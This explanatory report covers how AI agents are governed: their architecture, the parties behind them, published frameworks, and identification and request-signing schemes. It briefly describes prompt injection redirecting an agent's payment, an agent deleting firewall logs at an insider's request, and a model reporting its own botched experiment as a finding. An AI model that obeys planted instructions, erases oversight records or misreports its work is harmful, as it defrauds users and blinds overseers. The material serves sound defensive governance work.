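# Governing AI agents: identification, interruption, revocation and the conditions for deployment

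## What AI agents are and who is involved in running them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited direct supervision. It can send an email, book a room or move money itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. Agents often act on computers and services that belong to someone else. The governance of AI agents covers the technical measures, company rules and laws that keep this activity safe and make somebody answerable for it. Much of it is about what the people who build, deploy and use agents should be able to do: tell which agent did what, limit what it may do, stop it while it runs, and take its authority away. A company can often meet these demands inside its own systems, but this is much harder when one task involves a mail provider, a hotel, a bank and an airline, none of which controls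 the others.

### A matter of degree

In December 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper describes AI systems as more or less "agentic" rather than sorting them into agents and non-agents, and it breaks that property into four components.

Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity is how many fields, parties and tools the work involves, and how long the work lasts. A program that plays every board game expertly can handle more complex environments than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system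 reacts to the unexpected, which human customer-service staff do better than a rule-based phone menu. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions operates more independently than one that always needs a driver.

None of the four scales has a natural cut-off, and a system can score high on one and low on another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, pursued a very hard goal on its own, but its environment was limited to a chessboard. Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and a humanlike manner. In their account, people set the goals, and an agent does not need a body. Many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

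A scale is a sensible way to describe these systems but an awkward basis for a rule, which has to apply to some systems and not to others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a cutoff for its catalogue of agents. A system had to do most of a task without continuous user input and make at least three tool calls in a row from a high-level instruction. It also had to have write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things as well as read them, and to cope with vague instructions and new tasks. After further tests of importance and public availability, 30 of 95 candidates remained: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or computer, and 13 products for automating business processes. A regulator could borrow the first set of tests, but probably not the whole list, because the Index also excludes agents that companies run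 only internally and agents that only write code. It excludes them to keep the catalogue manageable and focused on products with broad reach, reasons that have little to do with risk.

### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a small firm wants to bring five people together for a two-day meeting. The office manager gives the job to an AI agent, which the firm rents from a software company. The agent sends the invitations, reserves hotel rooms, pays the hotel a deposit, and starts a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the first one's task) to book the flights. The goal is not especially complex, since a competent assistant could do all this in an afternoon. The environment is more complex because it includes at least four outside organisations. The agent needs more adaptability if the first hotel is full, and it has more independence if the office manager checks on it less often.

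At the centre of the agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot book anything. A second program wraps around the model, gives it tools and manages the exchange between the two. Engineers call this program a scaffold. A tool is a function that the scaffold can run, such as "send an email" or "reserve a room". Booking the hotel then goes roughly like this:

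1. The scaffold sends the model the office manager's request, the software company's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces a proposed action in a fixed format: use the reservation tool, at this hotel, for five rooms on these dates.
3. The scaffold reads the proposal. It can reject it, hold it until a person consents, or run the tool, attaching whatever credential the hotel requires.
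4. The hotel's booking system carries out the request or turns it down.
5. The result comes back, perhaps as a confirmation number or an error message. The scaffold adds it to the record and runs the model again.

The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. The gap between steps 3 and 4 matters a good deal for governance. Up to step 3, the software company can still prevent the action, because every proposal passes through its program. After step 4, the hotel has a reservation that remains in place even if the agent stops running.

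The scaffold usually reaches the hotel through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. If a service has no API, some agents use its website as a person would, by clicking and typing.

Two open standards now shape much of this traffic. The first, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools and data, much as USB-C gives electronic devices a common plug. Before it, every new data source needed its own custom connection, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In MCP, the host is the application that contains the agent, and each server offers particular tools. The host opens a separate client, or connection, to each server. Under the July 2026 version, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026),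 the host handles consent and authorization and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This protects the firm's privacy, and it also means that a hotel connected in this way cannot see the flights, the invitations or the original instruction.

Whereas MCP connects an agent to its tools, the second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before handing it work. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

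For the flights, this difference affects how much the software company can see. If it runs the sub-agent itself, it can record every step the sub-agent takes. If the main agent instead passes the job over A2A to a travel company's agent, the software company can see much less. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a rule of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without having to share their internal reasoning, plans or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation writes in a guide to the standard that what the other company's agent does inside its own process is "exactly what A2A does not describe".

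### The parties, and what each can see

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds and runs the agent on top of it, and the user starts the agent and gives it a goal. Others involved are the compute provider, which operates the machines, and third parties such as the external services that the agent acts on. None of them has both a full view of the meeting task and full control over it.

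| Party | In the meeting example | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that trained the model | Text going into and out of the model, if it also hosts the model; otherwise very little | How the model tends to behave; whether the deployer keeps access to a hosted model |
| Deployer | The software company that rents out the agent | The record of the loop, including each proposed action and each result | Tools, standing instructions, approval gates, and whether the agent runs |
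| User | The office manager, acting for the firm | Whatever the deployer's interface shows | The goal, the budget, and how much authority to hand over |
| Compute provider | The company whose data centre runs the software | Accounts, machines and traffic, but seldom the purpose of a task | Whether the machines run |
| External service | The mail provider, hotel, bank and airline | Only the requests that reach it | Whether to accept a request, and whether to undo it later |

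In practice the roles overlap. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that an outside programmer builds on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI is the developer, but it shares the deployer's role with the programmer, because it runs the model and the tools while the programmer supplies the interface and the instructions. A company that retrains someone else's model on its own data takes on part of the developer's role.

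There are also few developers. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once. The five people who receive the invitations are also third parties. They may not know that software wrote to them, since most of the catalogued agents do not disclose by default that they are AI.

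When something goes wrong, this division of roles makes it easy for each party to blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, and that this requires agreement on what careful developers, deployers and users ought to do. They propose seven practices as a start.

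### Capability and use at the end of 2026

Agents are now very good at long tasks with a checkable result, and worse at work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the first kind of ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that hard. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),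 some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Results are similar for office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not enough for anyone to accept the work without revision. One of them, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models under test. An agent would be making the same kind of mistake if its search tool broke and it concluded that a city was fully booked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newest models in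 November and found that they also fell short of the employee standard.

Companies, especially large ones, are deploying AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents a survey for the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey relies on 1,719 people's reports about their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against reading it as a count of all firms.

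### Failure, hijacking and misuse

An agent can do harm through failure, hijacking or misuse, which differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. In a failure, nobody intends harm, but the agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way. It might reserve rooms for the wrong week, or pay the deposit twice because the first confirmation arrived late. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent working for an honest user. For example, a web page the agent reads while comparing hotels might contain planted instructions to send the deposit to a different account, a technique called prompt injection. In misuse, the user intends the harm. Someone might use the same agent to reserve every room in town under false names, or to send fake invitations that collect passwords. Shavit and colleagues draw the same distinctions using the terms failure, vulnerability and abuse, where a vulnerability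 is the weakness that makes a hijacking possible.

The hotel often cannot tell which of these it is facing, because each can arrive as a well-formed request with a valid credential. The deployer is better placed to tell, because its record of the loop may show a proper instruction followed by a bad step, a sudden change of course just after the agent read an outside page, or a harmful request at the start. But a careful wrongdoer can still mislead the deployer by splitting a harmful job into requests that each look ordinary.

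## What the main governance frameworks ask for

Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices in 2023, and in 2026 government agencies and an international group of scientists published longer lists. These texts are advisory, but some binding laws, such as the EU's AI Act, also apply to certain agents.

### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues say that the deployer or the user should test whether an agent suits the task before it starts work. A person should approve high-stakes actions, and some actions should be off limits. The developer should give the model cautious defaults, such as assuming that users prefer not to spend money. The deployer should show the user what the agent has done, and a second AI system can check that record automatically. Each running agent could carry an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person. The user should be able to shut the agent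 down at any time.

The white paper was published as a contribution to a debate, not a finished standard, in the hope that it would help courts, lawmakers and the parties to contracts decide what counts as reasonable care. It offers no strong recommendations on how to divide accountability, and it lists 35 open questions under its seven practices, eight of them about interruption. It also acknowledges that the practices could not fully deal with the risks of the AI systems of 2023, and that none of them protects an agent from hijacking.

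### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a guide for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guide, titled *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It was the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world, according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, came out on 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

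IMDA's advice covers four dimensions: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and equip end users to act responsibly. For the five-person meeting, the firm would first decide whether an agent should pay hotel deposits at all, and would restrict its tools and data accordingly. It would name the people who answer for the agent and the payments that need their approval. It would test the agent on trial bookings and monitor it closely once it went live. The office manager would learn what the agent can do, what data it accesses, and what remains her responsibility.

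The May version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It has new material on systems of several agents, which may act in conflict with each other. Pricing agents, for example, may drift towards higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA also added the use of other companies' agents as a risk factor, because the buyer may know little about how they work. To check whether human approval is more than a formality, IMDA now suggests measuring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. Other additions cover the choice between fixed technical limits and written instructions to the model, the review of changes to one agent that could disrupt others, and the loss of skills among staff who rely on agents.

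IMDA acknowledges gaps, especially in identity. Most authorization systems use permissions fixed in advance, but an agent's needs may change during a task. Most authentication systems are designed for a single individual and work poorly for an agent that acts for several people or starts sub-agents. IMDA recommends interim practices until better standards arrive, and warns that some risk will remain whatever an organisation does.

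### Ten principles from an international meeting

Singapore also organised the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which met in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups, produced a research agenda and ten principles for managing agents. They describe the agenda as scientific, not as policy, and the principles are not legally binding.

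The principles cover an agent's design, testing and use. In design, an agent should have no more access than its current task needs ("least privilege"), an identity that others can verify, and records from which an investigator could reconstruct its actions. Before release, the people responsible should test it in realistic conditions, attack it to find weaknesses, and check how it behaves alongside other agents. Once it is in use, they should confirm that it still behaves as it did in testing, be able to interrupt it and understand its decisions, and keep people in charge of important decisions.

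Under each principle, the contributors divide the work among the companies that train models, build agents, deploy them and run the underlying cloud platforms, which is more useful than a general call for responsibility. They admit that the principles drawn from established security engineering already have working tools, while those for groups of agents are still largely a matter of research. They do not cover agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals, and they leave liability, insurance and the safe retirement of agents to future work.

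### Cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published security guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It was this group of allies' first joint guidance on agents, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, and group their recommendations by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents.

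The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access. They consider current methods of testing agent security so incomplete that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". Their guidance is not legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. In a follow-up for Australian organisations that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) included live monitoring and mechanisms to halt an agent among the possible safeguards.

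In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which may lead to standards for agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence and for agents to work securely on their users' behalf. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the early output as a request for information on securing agents, a series of listening sessions, and a concept paper on agent identity, with comments due in March and April. By July, NIST was also planning reports on security controls for AI systems. The early documents contain proposals and requests for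 comment but no settled requirements for companies, so NIST does not appear in the table below.

Chinese authorities have proposed a central public register of agents, which the other lists lack. A 2026 implementation guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a platform that would record each agent's developer, method of deployment, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Such a register could in principle help a hotel look up an unfamiliar agent, provided the hotel could also verify the agent's identity. A national standards committee is drafting common identity codes for agents and rules for registration and credentials. Another committee's framework requires "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems, and the industry ministry advises deployers not to let agents run with administrator privileges.

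### Where the lists agree and differ

| Practice | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Ten principles | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Optional identifier for each running agent; services may demand it when stakes are high | Unique, verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, user or department, in a central catalogue | Unique identifier that outside parties can verify | Separate keys or certificates for each agent; no access for agents missing from a trusted registry |
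| Limits on authority | Some actions barred; periodic time-outs until a person reauthorises the agent | Minimum tools and data; no more authority than the person granting it has | Minimum access for the current task, adjusted as the task changes | Minimum access; low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| Approval | For decisions too important to delegate, such as large irreversible payments | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user adds | At set points, depending on risk and reversibility; looser as the agent proves reliable | Before any high-impact action; designers or operators decide which, never the agent |
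| Logging | List of actions for the user | Record of actions, decisions and interactions | Tamper-evident record that allows reconstruction | Record of all operations, which the agent cannot alter |
| Interruption | Graceful shutdown by the user at any time, sub-agents included | Procedures to take a malfunctioning agent offline | Power to pause, redirect, stop and reverse, which the agent cannot tamper with | Live monitoring and interruption during a task |
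| Revocation | User can withdraw access, for example to financial credentials | Authority limited by time or session; removal of identities no longer needed | Time-limited credentials; retirement left to future work | Extra rights end with the sub-task; credentials expire with the job |
| Accountability | At least one person or organisation for each uncompensated direct harm | Deploying organisations and human overseers; contracts settle duties between companies | Duties divided by role; liability left open | Organisations define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies |

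All four lists include limits on what an agent can do, a human check before the riskiest steps, record-keeping and a way to stop the agent. Some also agree on how to enforce the limits. IMDA prefers software that blocks a forbidden tool to a prompt that tells the agent not to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want limits that an agent cannot override.

The frameworks differ on how much risk is acceptable. IMDA gives the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. The agent calculates salaries, checks expense claims and pays staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the total payment. Salary figures and bank details stay inside secure hardware that the agent cannot read and that blocks any action outside the credential. The controls are impressive, but payroll is not a low-risk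 task, and an organisation that strictly followed the cybersecurity agencies' advice would not give it to an agent. The agencies also explain how to get approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect some organisations to go further than they advise. They present their caution as temporary, until testing and standards mature.

Their positions on identification differ partly because they have different systems in mind. Shavit and colleagues are considering the whole public internet, and want identification to stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance of how people use AI. The agencies are mainly considering a single organisation's systems, and would refuse access to any unregistered agent. An organisation can run a strict registry for its own systems, but the hotel in the meeting example has no access to the firm's registry, and the firm cannot add the hotel's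 agents to it without the hotel's help.

### Who has to do what

The frameworks often assign the same duty to different parties, partly because they use the same word for different companies. Shavit and colleagues would call the software company in the meeting example the deployer. IMDA's use of the term includes organisations that use an agent they bought, so the firm is the deployer and the software company is a "system provider". A contract that says only "the deployer shall keep logs" could leave each company expecting the other to keep them.

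The frameworks divide responsibility for stopping an agent differently. Shavit and colleagues propose that the deployer guarantee the user an off switch, with the deployer and the data-centre operator as backups if the user cannot or will not act. Under the ten principles, the company that builds the agent also builds the off switch, the deployer decides when to use it, and whoever controls the machines must undo the agent's effects on them where necessary. IMDA asks the deploying organisation to design shutdown procedures. These arrangements could work together, but only if the companies agree in advance who does which part.

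The frameworks also assign responsibility for agents' identities differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners direct their advice on building identities into agents mainly at developers, while IMDA wants the deploying organisation to issue and track identities from one central system. The ten principles make the agent's builder responsible for issuing credentials, the deployer for managing them, and the cloud platform for making stolen credentials useless elsewhere. This division is the clearest, though it depends on all three companies using compatible systems.

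Of the practices on these lists, revocation is the furthest from a testable requirement. The agencies come closest when they tell organisations to revoke extra rights "immediately when finished" with a sub-task. In its advice on identity, IMDA favours permissions that expire after a set time or at the end of a session, but it sets no maximum period. The ten principles call for time-limited credentials, but they list revoking a retired agent's credentials among the problems for future work. If the firm withdrew the agent's authority, an inspector would also need to know which services must then refuse the agent, how many minutes each has to do so, whether a deposit already on its way to the bank counts as a failure, and what evidence would show that the flight-booking sub-agent had lost its access too.

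### Evidence of take-up

IMDA presents 14 examples from companies and public bodies, along with its own study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant. In one example, Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, once the requester confirms its proposal. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

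The drug company MSD, with 75,000 employees, ranks agents on five levels of independence and reviews the higher levels more strictly. It was still building the software to enforce its rules on the most independent agents as they run. By default, MSD also confines agents in other companies' products to those products, because nobody may have fully tested how they behave across platforms. This sensibly avoids the problem of governing one task across many services, but it would rule out the meeting task, which requires an agent to work across services.

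Such examples show that companies can carry out these practices, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because Singapore invited organisations to submit cases of responsible deployment and a company with poor controls has little reason to volunteer.

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives a broader picture because Staufer and colleagues selected its 30 agents themselves. They found a general lack of disclosure, which falls short of even the modest aim that people should know when they are dealing with an AI. But the Index is more a baseline than a measure of compliance, because only OpenAI's list, of the four in the table, existed throughout 2025, and it left identification optional in many circumstances. A later edition could show whether the 2026 guidance changed anything, particularly if it recorded who can stop each agent and how long it takes to withdraw access.

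### Is this more than ordinary security practice?

Most of this advice is arguably established security practice applied to agents. Minimum access, separate credentials, protected logs and rehearsed responses to incidents all predate language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners largely agree. They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and tell organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks.

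One of the agencies' own scenarios supports the objection. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider without special privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Avoiding both of the mistakes in this scenario is already ordinary practice. The agent had more access than patching requires, and nothing checked whether the insider had the right to delete logs.

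However, the agencies themselves observe that controls designed for people do not always carry over to agents, as the identity gaps described by IMDA show. A company knows how to give an employee an account, but it is less clear how to give one to an agent that works for five people with different permissions and passes part of its authority to sub-agents that exist for a few minutes. Stopping an agent is also harder than removing an employee's access to the company's systems, because the employee can still tell a colleague which bookings are half finished. If an agent stops abruptly, there may be nobody who knows.

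The objection is therefore right about most items on the lists, but that is a poor reason to ignore them. Familiar advice still helps if companies are not following it, and the paper that sets out the ten principles says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It also says better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

Some of that pressure may come from customers and regulators. Pillsbury expects NIST's standards could influence procurement requirements and supervision, and Crowell & Moring advises companies to anticipate rising compliance expectations and document how they reduce risk. A bank that buys an agent could write several of the practices into its contract today, including separate credentials and approval for payments. For revocation, it would have to set the deadline and the list of services itself.

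## Identifying an agent and tracing its actions to someone responsible

When the meeting agent asks a hotel for five rooms, the hotel might want to know which agent sent the request, whether the sender really is that agent, who will pay if something goes wrong, and whether the agent is reliable. People use the word "identity" for all four questions, but the hotel needs a different mechanism to answer each one.

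An identifier is a label for one agent, or one running copy of it, that others can link to information about it. Anyone can copy a label, so an identifier alone does not prove which agent is using it. Authentication is checking that an agent is the one its identifier names. Attribution is tracing an action, afterwards if necessary, to the agent and to a person or organisation responsible for it. A certificate is a claim about an agent's properties that somebody vouches for, such as a claim that the agent deletes private data after use.

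An agent can have one of these without the others. A hotel could authenticate the same agent on every visit and still not know who runs it. The police could attribute a scam to someone through bank records even if the agent never had an identifier. A certificate is also only as reliable as its issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The paper therefore argues that certificates should contain only claims that somebody can feasibly establish. An auditor could confirm that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions, but probably not that the agent will never overspend.

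### What the label refers to

"The meeting agent" could mean the language model, the product the software company built on it, the copy of that product now working on this meeting, or, loosely, the people who set it to work.

| What someone might identify | In the meeting example | What this helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company's language model | Finding a fault that many products share | Which product acted |
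| Product | The software company's agent, with its tools and standing instructions | Holding the software company to its claims | Which customer's task went wrong |
| Running copy | The agent working on this one meeting | Investigating or stopping a single task | Who gave it the task, unless a record links the two |
| Person or organisation | The office manager and her firm | Compensation and legal action | Whether she wanted the action or the agent went wrong |

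*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an April survey of standards and research, draws similar distinctions between a model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority someone has delegated to it. It warns that conflating these leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes labelling the running copy, or instance, which is roughly one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing labels are too coarse to separate them. A user account distinguishes the office manager from other customers, but not this week's meeting from last week's. An access token for the hotel's booking system identifies a customer or device only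 at that hotel, so if the agent starts to misbehave, the hotel and the airline cannot tell that they have the same problem.

### What a record would hold

In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues use "ID" to mean an identifier together with information about the instance. They suggest an identifier in two parts. The meeting agent's identifier might be `meetingagent-4.2:81c07`, where every copy of the product shares the part before the colon and only this copy has the part after it. They tentatively suggest that the information include at least a system card (the published description of a system and its test results), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any instances that started this one or that it started.

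A fuller record could add the deployer's name, the agent's standing instructions or an auditor's certificate, but not everyone should see all of it. The hotel needs to know whom to contact about a problem, but the standing instructions may contain the firm's private information, and the deployer might release the office manager's name only to the authorities. The record also has to outlast the agent, because the hotel may discover a problem weeks after the meeting.

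A narrow version of such a record already exists for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry that gives each contributor a permanent identifier and a public page listing its name, type, base model and version, the human who operates it, and its published work. A journal could look up the identifier when a paper arrives, but the record would not show that the sender is entitled to use that identifier. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues note the same problem with ORCID, the numbering scheme for human researchers, since nobody can reliably verify that a person who gives a number is the researcher it belongs to. A registry of agents therefore also needs some form of authentication.

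### A signed request, step by step

Websites already try to recognise automated visitors, with limited success. Many programs send a short text that names them, but any other program can copy it. Sites also look at the IP address, which identifies the connection a request comes from, but customers of a cloud platform may share an address or be given one that another customer used before. A program could agree a password with each site, but this is practical only for a few partners, not for the whole web.

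*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes digital signatures instead. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the draft on 1 September 2026, and its details may still change. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests using the standard that the draft builds on.

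A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody can use it to make one. For the hotel booking, this would work as follows:

1. The software company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent's model proposes the booking, the scaffold writes the request and signs it with the private key. It attaches the signature, the directory's address, a label for the key, and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
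3. The hotel's server goes to the directory's address and fetches the public key over an encrypted connection. If it has dealt with this company recently, it can use a saved copy.
4. The server checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts of the request or signed them with a different key. The server also looks at the expiry time.
5. The hotel looks up who stands behind the directory. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a card for this purpose, on which the company would publish the agent's identity, its purpose, how often it expects to send requests, and its keys.
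6. The hotel decides whether to take the booking.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed the covered parts of the request. The hotel can then recognise the same visitor next month, even if the company has changed its keys, because the directory's address stays the same. Meunier and Major are clear that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The company writes the card itself, so the card helps the hotel only if the hotel already has some reason to trust the company.

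The signature also identifies only the software company. Under the draft, the agent's provider holds the key, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to an individual person, because sites could use them to track people. So the hotel learns nothing about the firm or the office manager. If five guests fail to arrive and the hotel wants its money, it has to ask the software company, which can search its records for the running copy of the agent, the customer's account and the person who gave the instruction. Internet providers do something similar when they name a customer in response to a criminal investigation. This arrangement is sensible, provided the company keeps those records and responds to the hotel's request.

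A more technical weakness is that the signature, at a minimum, covers the hotel's web address and the directory's address but not the content of the request. This matters a lot for bookings and payments. Someone who observed the agent's request for five rooms could attach the same signature to a request for fifty, and it would pass the hotel's check until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which is still long enough for fraud. To prevent this, an agent can also sign a digital fingerprint of the content. They leave this optional because most automated visitors only read pages and would gain little from the extra work, but a hotel that takes bookings this way should require it.

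Anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures. The software company can delete the key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's saved copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. The draft contains no faster way to revoke a key. If a request arrives without a signature, the hotel cannot tell whether it came from a person, an ordinary program, or an agent whose provider has not adopted the system.

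### What current methods miss

Otsuka and colleagues, who reviewed about 80 sources, consider authentication the most mature part of the field. Inside a single organisation, for example, software can check which program is running, and on which machine, before issuing it a short-lived credential. The payments company Block uses such a system in production. But Otsuka and colleagues object that all current mechanisms authenticate the "container" and not the "content", meaning that they can confirm which process is connected but not what instructions it is following.

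The survey lists five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- Nobody can verify an agent's intent. An agent that obeys instructions planted on a web page passes the same checks as before.
- When one agent delegates to another, and that one to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action.
- A valid credential does not guarantee that its rightful holder is using it, or that only one copy of the agent is.
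- Organisations often cannot observe the agents they are supposed to govern. Strict rules can make this worse, because employees whose agents lack approved credentials may move them to places where nobody keeps logs.
- Checking cryptographic proofs for very large numbers of agents costs computing time and energy, and nobody has good measurements of how much.

Otsuka and colleagues call these gaps structural and think that more engineering alone will not close them. For the problem of intent, this seems too harsh on identification, which was never meant to reveal intent, just as a passport does not show a border guard what the traveller plans to do. If someone hijacks the meeting agent, the hotel can still use its signature to find the software company, whose logs are the most likely place to find evidence of the hijacking. The gap in delegation is more serious because it prevents the agent's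 actions from being traced to someone responsible.

These limits do not yet matter for many organisations, because they have not given their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When agents share a key, a record of its use cannot show which agent took an action.

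### Five hard cases

Suppose the software company moves the meeting agent to a newer model after it has booked the hotel but before it has booked the flights. The same company still answers for the agent, so attribution is unaffected, and the signing key need not change. But certificates based on tests of the old model may not hold for the new one. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that a change of model should change the system's part of the identifier. A link from the new record to the old one would then let the hotel match the booking to the agent that made it. However, companies do not always keep such records up to date. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without revising the system card.

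A stricter approach makes the software part of the identity. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that identifies the operator by biometrics, treats the agent's program as its identity, and produces cryptographic proofs that the approved program is the one that ran. This would reveal whether someone had secretly substituted another program. But a harmless update in the middle of a task would also change the agent's identity, so a hotel would no longer recognize the agent that made a booking when it tried to amend it. Proofs about the software company's program also might not reveal a change to a model that runs on the model developer's servers.

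Copying is harder to deal with. If the software company duplicates the agent just before it pays the deposit, both copies have the same history and both may pay. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues would treat the copies as separate instances, each with its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. This works if the deployer does the copying and can see it happen, but a user can avoid the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone who copies the agent's credential as well as its software can run hundreds of copies under one identity, for instance to inflate a reputation score or rig a vote. Special hardware can make copying harder by tying a credential to a protected area of a machine, though in their view it does not rule copying out.

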